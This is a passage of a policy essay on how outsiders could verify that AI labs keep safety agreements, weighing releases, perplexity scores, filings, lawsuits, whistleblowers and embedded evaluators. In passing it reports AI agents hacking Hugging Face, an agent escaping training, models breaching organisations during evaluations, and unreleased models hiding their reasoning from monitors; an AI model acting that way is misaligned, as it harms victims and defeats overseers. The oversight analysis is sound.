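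A required safety case is less rigid. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. MIRI notes that airlines, oil and gas companies and medical device makers commonly have to produce one. A lab would have to explain why its tests were good enough for the way it planned to use the model, not just report that it had run them, and reviewers could challenge weak steps in the argument. But two competent reviewers might disagree about whether the case succeeded, so a poor safety case would rarely be clear proof of cheating.

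A missing safety case would be much clearer evidence of a breach than a weak one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement can treat refusal to co-operate as itself a violation. If the labs agreed that using a model internally without first filing a safety case was a breach, a verifier would need only the dates of filing and first use. The verifier would already have the filing date, but to learn the date of first use it would need complete logs from the lab or an insider willing to disclose it.

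## Releases, hiring, filings and lawsuits as evidence

A verifier needs a lab's logs or an insider to learn when the lab first used a model internally. Rivals with neither can still study public information about the models the lab sells, the people it recruits, the research it publishes, and the disclosures that investors, regulators and courts require. A breach could affect any of these, but so could ordinary business decisions, and much of the evidence appears after the breach is over.

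### New models

A lab that had secretly trained through a pause or exceeded a compute cap would probably release a better model than its rivals expected, but so would a lab that had found a better training method. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A lab whose methods are six months ahead gets about 1.4 times as much from each FLOP, so its permitted run of 10^26 FLOP would match a rival's run of 1.4 × 10^26. Going 30% over the cap, as in the earlier example, would give a lab a smaller advantage.

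Release dates are just as ambiguous. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's allegations that OpenAI brought forward the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by a day, and replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation. If that is true, the early launch would have been a good clue to a breach under an agreement that required a minimum testing period, but a false alarm under a compute cap.

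Releases also come late. A lab that spent 90 days on a forbidden run and two months on reinforcement learning and testing would release the model five months after the breach began.

Price and speed are clues to a model's size, because a larger model needs more calculation for each token. But the compute used in training also depends on the amount of data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, and about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 100 trillion. Both versions would cost the same to run and answer equally fast, but the second would break a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Price and speed are also imperfect clues to size, because labs cut prices to win customers and use better chips or software to make their models faster.

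### Models that stay inside the lab

All these clues disappear if the lab doesn't release the model. OpenAI said the models behind the Hugging Face attack included an "even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6. In November, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know exactly which models were involved. If the unreleased model had stayed in its test environment, OpenAI would have had much less reason to mention it.

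A lab that holds back a model loses sales, but it can still use the model to help build the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share-offering document that using its models to build better ones is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If a lab secretly trained a model in breach of an agreement and used it this way, the first visible result might be a later model whose own training broke no rules. Under Musk's version of restraint, labs would train freely but withhold new capabilities from the public, which would make every lab's releases weaker evidence of what it had trained.

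### Published measures of progress

Labs could instead publish a measure of progress that covers their unreleased models. Late in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that the lab has kept out of its training data. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next, its score over N tokens is

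log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. A model that scores 0.99 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki says a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

Pachocki expects further new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants labs to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

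A sudden fall in a lab's score could be a sign of a forbidden training run. But OpenAI's score fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A rival who saw only the scores couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

A lab could also break a compute cap by using reinforcement learning to make its models much better, and still publish an honest score that barely moved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly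 a measurement artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

Scores from different labs are hard to compare because each lab has its own way of dividing text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose one lab's model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 nats per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another's has 0.90 with tokens that average five. The second model is better despite its higher log-perplexity, because it scores 0.26 bits per byte and the first scores 0.29.

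Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data, which comes from OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman calls this access a special case. Even if all the labs used the same data, a lab could submit an older model's score and claim it came from its best model, so an outsider would have to confirm which model the lab had tested.

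### Job advertisements and missing papers

Job advertisements could be one of the earliest clues to a secret training run, because a lab might advertise for engineers months before starting it. But a growing lab advertises for engineers all the time, and a lab could also staff the project without hiring anyone. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so moving 100 of them to a secret project would affect less than 2% of its staff. If several pretraining specialists suddenly left a lab that claimed to have paused, they might have had nothing to do, or a rival might just have offered them more money.

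Job advertisements are more useful for checking whether a lab has assigned staff to a duty it accepted. The White House Accord, for instance, requires each company to have an internal team checking its controls. If a company has advertised no such jobs and no employee publicly describes doing this work, rivals could reasonably ask the company who is on the team.

A lab that stops publishing research on a subject may be hiding its work in that area, or it may only be protecting a commercial advantage. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands. A lab may also have legal reasons for silence. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores, but notes that the company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share offering. Investors could also ask why the scores weren't in the offering document.

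Even confirming that a lab has stopped publishing takes time. If a lab averages one paper a month on pretraining and the papers appear at random, it will publish nothing in about 5% of three-month periods. A 90-day training run could therefore finish before the gap looked unusual.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and filed publicly on 26 October (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026). In the section on risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic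 Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Anthropic's releases had given little hint of the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company launched Opus 5.5 in late September, but a lab can release new models by further training an existing base model while it postpones the next one. NDTV doesn't say when the delay began, and it may overlap with the delay from November to January that Amodei presents as an experiment. If it had ended by the time Anthropic filed, it had begun by late September, at least a month before the public learned of it.

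The same problem would arise under an agreed pause. A lab that had stopped pretraining could look much like one that was continuing in secret, so an honest lab would have trouble proving that it had stopped.

The S-1 also shows that a company may qualify its public statements when it has to answer to investors. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote there that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival that read Amodei's essay as a promise about Anthropic's own schedule would have been mistaken.

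Filings are reliable evidence in one respect, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. But they cover what matters to investors, and a company's lawyers might see a successful secret training run as good news. Filings can also omit important information for months. Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing. It filled in the table on 2 November, with a total of $895.4 billion.

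Another company's filing may be more informative about a lab than the lab's own. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing disclosed a reported contract for Anthropic to rent computing power from xAI at $1.25 billion a month. But rivals can't count on seeing every lab's documents. OpenAI submitted its offering papers confidentially in June, according to Lyn (2026) in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

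### What regulators and courts can obtain

A regulator can subpoena internal messages, logs and budgets, which could show that a lab knew it was breaking an agreement. Such documents are harder to explain innocently than a price or a release date, but obtaining them can take months.

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of the month, he served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended.

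Even then, the state says in its complaint, OpenAI handed over "just a smattering" of public information, some self-serving blog posts and a few dozen partly redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

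Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a fuller account of what happened could come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Myrow cautions that the public may not see it if the parties settle before trial. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, which should at least make it harder for evidence to disappear.

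The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry, as an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years.

A regulator may also be investigating something other than a breach of a safety agreement. The 42 attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June wanted documents on advertising, user data, effects on minors and company policies, among other subjects. OpenAI could answer most of those requests without producing any training logs.

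### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several accidents in 2026 give some idea of how long outsiders take to learn what happened inside a lab, though none was a breach of an agreement between labs.

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from the Associated Press and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report gives the date OpenAI discovered the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) places the Australian incident in June, and Business Today mentioned it at the end of September. The Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of incidents going back to April, and the Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's account of the September escape.

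| Incident | Event | Lab's discovery | Public disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 7 days; 12 days |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian government health portal | June | Unclear | By the end of September | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during evaluations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
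| OpenAI agent escapes during training and reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

Before filing its S-1, Anthropic published a post about three of the evaluation incidents that the filing describes, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth. NDTV calls the incidents previously undisclosed, but treating the S-1 as the first disclosure would overstate the delay by about three months.

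Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did because it was the victim and could see the damage. A secret training run on a lab's own chips would have no victim to report it. OpenAI's quick disclosure in September came days after it published a new policy on reporting incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company promised to lean towards transparency even when it wasn't sure an incident was significant. The policy may have helped, but a lab that was deliberately cheating would not intend to follow such a policy.

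The table also leaves out incidents the public hasn't heard about. California counted 27 public incidents at OpenAI and more than 80 in all. If both counts use the same definition, more than 50 incidents were still undisclosed when the state sued, and some may already have gone undisclosed for longer than any incident in the table.

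## Leaks and employee disclosures

Some OpenAI employees presumably knew about the incidents that California says the company did not disclose. Some employees would also know about a secret breach of an agreement between labs. One of them could warn the other labs within days and give them the kind of internal messages that California's attorney general has spent months trying to get. Whether anyone would do so depends on how many people understood what they were seeing and what they would risk by speaking up.

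### Who would know

| Breach | Who could notice | What might mislead them | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run during a pause | Pretraining researchers, engineers who run the chips | The lab calls the run a hardware test | Job logs, chip schedules |
| Training run over a compute cap | The few people who add up the whole run | Each team sees only a permitted part | Compute budgets |
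| Weaker model given to testers | Staff who prepare models for testing | Managers say the stronger model isn't finished | Dated model files |
| New model used during a waiting period | Researchers who use it | The project has a safety label | Access logs, messages |

Hundreds of people could contribute to a breach of a compute cap while very few know about it. In the earlier example, a lab's main training run and later reinforcement learning exceed the cap only when added together. If different teams handle the two stages, each team sees a job within the limit. Only the few people who allocate chips to both teams would know the total.

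A lab could divide the work like this on purpose. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how splitting up secret plans limited the damage from any one leak. Splitting up the work would probably be harder in a research lab, where engineers compare results to find out why a run is going badly, and where other teams would want to know why 37,000 chips were unavailable.

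Four things must happen before an insider gives the other labs evidence they can act on. She must recognise the breach, which requires knowing both the agreement's terms and what the lab is doing, and then decide to report it. Next, she must find someone who can act on the report and may legally receive it. Finally, that person must believe her, which is much more likely if she has a job log than if she only overheard a conversation. Suppose that in a given year half of insiders recognise the breach, a tenth of those decide to report it, half of those reach the right person, and 40% of those convince that person. With these invented figures, each insider has a 1% chance of making a usable disclosure that year.

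### The chance that somebody talks

If each of n insiders has the same chance p of making a usable disclosure in a year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each insider independently has a 1% chance per year of disclosing a breach, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 39% with 50 insiders and over 99% with 500. But a secret training run may last only 90 days, and the chances over that period are about 12% and 71%.

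Nobody seems to have measured p for AI labs. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p for three secrets that insiders exposed: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people involved and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%. PRISM lasted six years and he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, so p was about 4.1 × 10^-6 per person per year, or one in 240,000. For the FBI laboratory, with 500 people and six years, p was 2.45 × 10^-4, about one in 4,000.

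The table puts his highest and lowest values into the simple formula.

| Value of p per year | 50 insiders, one year | 500 insiders, one year | 500 insiders, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 39% | 99% | 71% |
| 0.0245% (FBI laboratory) | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3% |
| 0.00041% (PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Grimes's own formula is slightly different. For a constant number of insiders N, the chance of exposure within t years is

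1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

This gives almost the same answers when leaks are rare. But it treats the chance of a leak within a year as a yearly rate, so its first-year result can't exceed 63%, however many people know. With 500 insiders who each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, it gives 63% instead of 99%.

Within days, nmrqip (2016) pointed out another mistake in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. For a shrinking group of insiders, Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size did not change. Another commenter objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one value was over 50 times the other two.

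Hagen's criticisms matter more for AI labs. Grimes counted whole institutions, although far fewer people may have known the secret. If only 300 NSA staff understood PRISM, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes notes that 28 FBI examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 gives a p of about 0.44%, not far from the illustrative 1%. He deliberately chose large numbers to get a low estimate. But he could study only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimate up, and nobody can count the secrets that didn't. For a lab, values of p from 1 in 240,000 to 1% or more are defensible, so the formula can't be used to predict whether a particular breach would come out.

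Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. The NSA's critics could still object to PRISM when it was exposed after six years, but a lab that kept a training run secret for six months might already have used the model to build its successor.

The assumption that insiders decide independently is also doubtful. Grimes states it explicitly in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. People at one lab share managers, lawyers and rumours, so a dismissal could frighten everyone at once, and one person's disclosure might encourage others to confirm it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab's staff are frightened, with p = 0.1%, and a 50% chance that they feel free to speak, with p = 1.9%. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of a disclosure among 500 insiders falls from 99% to about 70%.

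### How corporate fraud comes to light

Better data exist on fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did. Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators each revealed 13%, and auditors revealed 10.5%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, revealed 7%.

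Employees' share may be higher than this, since staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. But the data cover only frauds that were discovered, so they don't show how often employees who knew of a fraud kept quiet. Also, not every group in the study has an equivalent in an agreement between labs, since a breach might not hurt shareholders.

In 45% of the cases that employees revealed, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of those who were named, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

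Money seems to have encouraged employees to reveal fraud. Under a US law on fraud against the government, people who bring useful information receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are more likely in healthcare, where employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections US employees gained after the Enron and WorldCom scandals had any effect.

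Labs could write a reward for reporting breaches into their agreement. An employee who thinks she has an 80% chance of losing $2 million in shares if she reports a breach expects to lose $1.6 million on average. A 20% chance of a $10 million reward would be worth $2 million on average, which would outweigh that loss but perhaps not the loss of her career. Rewards would also attract more mistaken reports, so the labs would need someone to check the reports.

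### Warnings from inside the labs in 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

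These employees recognised a problem early and emailed executives who could fix it, but the public learned of the emails only on 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack. The emails would have achieved even less if they had reported a breach that the executives themselves had ordered.

Two days after that article, OpenAI announced that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, The Straits Times). The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

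All three dispute the company's explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which examined the attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that labs are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she replied that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove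 it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It says the three researchers broke its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with METR. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also claims to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but it doesn't describe the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

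Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from the three. In September, Balesni wrote on X that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak said he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does. OpenAI says it dismissed them for how they handled information, but anyone who wanted to prove a breach would have to hand over information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three feared that communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

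Their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would matter just as much under an agreement between labs, because an employee who doesn't know which documents she may show an outside assessor will probably show none.

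Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a pretext for firing him because he took security concerns to the board, a claim thezvi finds credible.

A much larger group of insiders spoke anonymously in November. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…* summarises an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders argued that new training should stop. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

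These sources suggest that lab staff talk far more readily than Grimes's lowest estimate implies. Wang counted 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and guessed that they were 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which would make the total about 14,000 to 17,000. If all the Axios sources worked at the labs, 24 of them would be at least 0.14% of that workforce, over 300 times Grimes's figure for PRISM. But the sources expressed a general worry, which is much easier than documenting a particular breach. A rival lab that read the article would have learned that insiders were alarmed about unreleased models, but it couldn't have shown that anyone had broken a rule.

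### Contracts and shares

An employee who wants to report a breach may have signed a contract that forbids it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

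Owning shares can keep employees quiet even without such a contract. An employee who exposes a breach may reduce the value of her own shares and her colleagues', while a successful secret run could make them all richer. Anthropic's share offering may weaken the company's hold over its staff, because people who can sell their shares on a public market have less to lose when they leave. But public trading also means that bad news can cost employees money the same day.

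### What the law protects

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, these reports can cover a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that endanger 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage.

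Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and a quarterly summary to officers and directors. A 90-day training run could be nearly over before the directors read about it. California's law also protects reports to the state attorney general and federal authorities, but its special protections don't extend to telling a journalist or a rival lab. They cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who schedules chips might be the best witness to a secret run but not be covered.

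Other laws leave similar gaps. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no employee protections comparable to SB 53's, so staff in New York would depend mainly on the state's general whistleblower law. In the European Union, a general directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission has an online channel for such reports, but neither makes a private agreement between companies part of EU law.

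Congress has not passed an AI whistleblower law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors, including the engineer in the example. It would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal AI-related law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It is unclear whether SB 53's employee protections would remain in force.

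These laws would probably not protect a disclosure just for revealing that a lab broke a private agreement with other labs. Sayidali and colleagues write that the employees who signed the 2024 letter had the same problem, because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal. Skipping a test for biological weapons might count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but going 30% over a compute cap would be harder to classify as one.

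The labs could close part of this gap themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so if a lab copied the agreement into its framework, a safety employee who reported a breach of the agreement would also be reporting a violation of SB 53. Each lab could also promise in its employment contracts not to dismiss, sue or take shares from anyone who reports a suspected breach to an agreed assessor. This would protect engineers and contractors too, and the labs could do it without waiting for Congress to act.

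### Fewer human witnesses

These protections are for people, and a secret project may need fewer people as AI systems take over research and engineering. If agents did the work of 450 of the 500 insiders in the earlier example, the chance of a disclosure within a year would fall from over 99% to 39%, even if p stayed at 1%. The chance might well fall further, because the remaining 50 would probably be senior people with more shares and closer ties to management. If Korbak is right that labs are losing the ability to monitor their agents' thinking, some of those 50 might not recognise a breach.

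AI agents leave logs that an employee could copy, but the lab controls the logs and decides who may read them. An agreement could instead require a minimum number of human witnesses. For example, 20 named employees from different teams might have to sign a statement of each large training run's purpose and total FLOP. If each has a 1% chance of disclosing a breach within a year (p = 1%), the chance that at least one does so is only 18%. But Dyck and colleagues found that many employees who exposed fraud did so largely to avoid legal liability for their own part in it. Someone who had signed a false statement would have a similar reason to come forward.

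## Evaluators, auditors and inspectors inside a lab

An employee who exposes a breach may lose her job and her shares. An evaluator from an outside organisation has neither at stake, and can search for a breach instead of waiting to come across one. The evaluator can also see records that rivals cannot get from permits, satellite images or share filings.

### What someone inside can see

Job logs list what the lab's chips have been running. In the earlier example, a lab hid a breach of a compute cap by recording its reinforcement learning as a separate experiment. An evaluator could check for this by tracing the finished model back through its earlier checkpoints (saved copies) and adding up the compute used by every job that changed it. She could also test the checkpoints to find out whether the lab gave outside testers a weaker version than its researchers use. Access records show when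 staff first used a model, and dated test results show whether the safety tests were done before then.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because logs can be misleading. If a job labelled "hardware test" ran on 40,000 chips for two months, the engineer who scheduled it should be able to explain why.

Who picks the interviewees matters a great deal. Suppose a lab has 5,300 employees, as Anthropic had in September, and 50 of them know about a secret run. If evaluators interview 40 employees at random, they have about a 32% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If they choose the 40 at random from the 500 who train models or run the chips, and all 50 are in that group, the chance is about 99%. If the lab chooses the 40, it can make sure none of them knows.

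Evaluators can search only the systems they have access to. A lab could carry out a forbidden run on rented chips with separate logs, and an evaluator studying model behavior might have no right to see the cloud invoices.

### From a single test to a whole-lab inspection

| Arrangement | What the reviewers see | When | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off model test | One model, often an early version | Usually before a release | Other models, and how the lab trained this one |
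| Periodic audit | Internal models and the records the lab supplies | Every few months | A breach between audits, if the lab leaves it out of the records |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, much as an employee would | Continuously | Work outside the agreed systems or questions |
| Whole-lab inspection | Messages, logs, code, chip data and the premises | Continuously | Work at undeclared sites |

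One-off tests are the oldest of these arrangements. OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the teams tested whether the model could work independently for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or hack. Such tests could help enforce a capability cap if the testers had the right model, but they wouldn't show how much compute had gone into it.

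METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to an audit. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included confidential information only if the companies had approved it. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. If audits came every six months, a 90-day training run that began just after one audit would finish about three months before the next. The auditors might still find the run in the logs, but only after the lab had the model.

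*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the most intrusive version, in which the United States and China put inspectors in each other's frontier labs. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read company messages, work logs, code and data on chip use, but couldn't change anything. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, they would check the jobs using the most compute first. A secret run on 50,000 of a lab's million chips would be among the first they checked, unless the lab had split it into many small jobs.

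AI Frontiers says inspections inside labs are possible now, without the tamper-proof chips and sensors that other proposals need. It claims that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing systems. It seems right that inspectors could get this access, but nobody has tested whether they could catch a lab that was trying to fool them. They would also need a separate count of the country's chips to make sure no large project was outside the labs they were inspecting.

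The inspectors would learn trade secrets. According to the commentary, this would change little because governments can already steal them through spies and hacking. The argument is weaker for companies. Anthropic can't legally hack OpenAI, so sending inspectors there would give it secrets it couldn't otherwise get and could use immediately.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to track decisions about training and release, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

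On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that the first team with employee-like access came from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what they cover.

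METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

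The ban on seeing the architecture would make a compute cap harder to check. An evaluator who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the FLOP used in training. Without the size, she would have to estimate it from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation rate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

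In a separate review, begun earlier in the year, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

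The review still let outsiders compare Anthropic's behaviour with its rules. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has promised its own account of where it stands. If the threshold had been part of an agreement between labs, rivals would have had a serious reason to ask questions, but they couldn't have examined the redacted evidence.

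### OpenAI's four pilots

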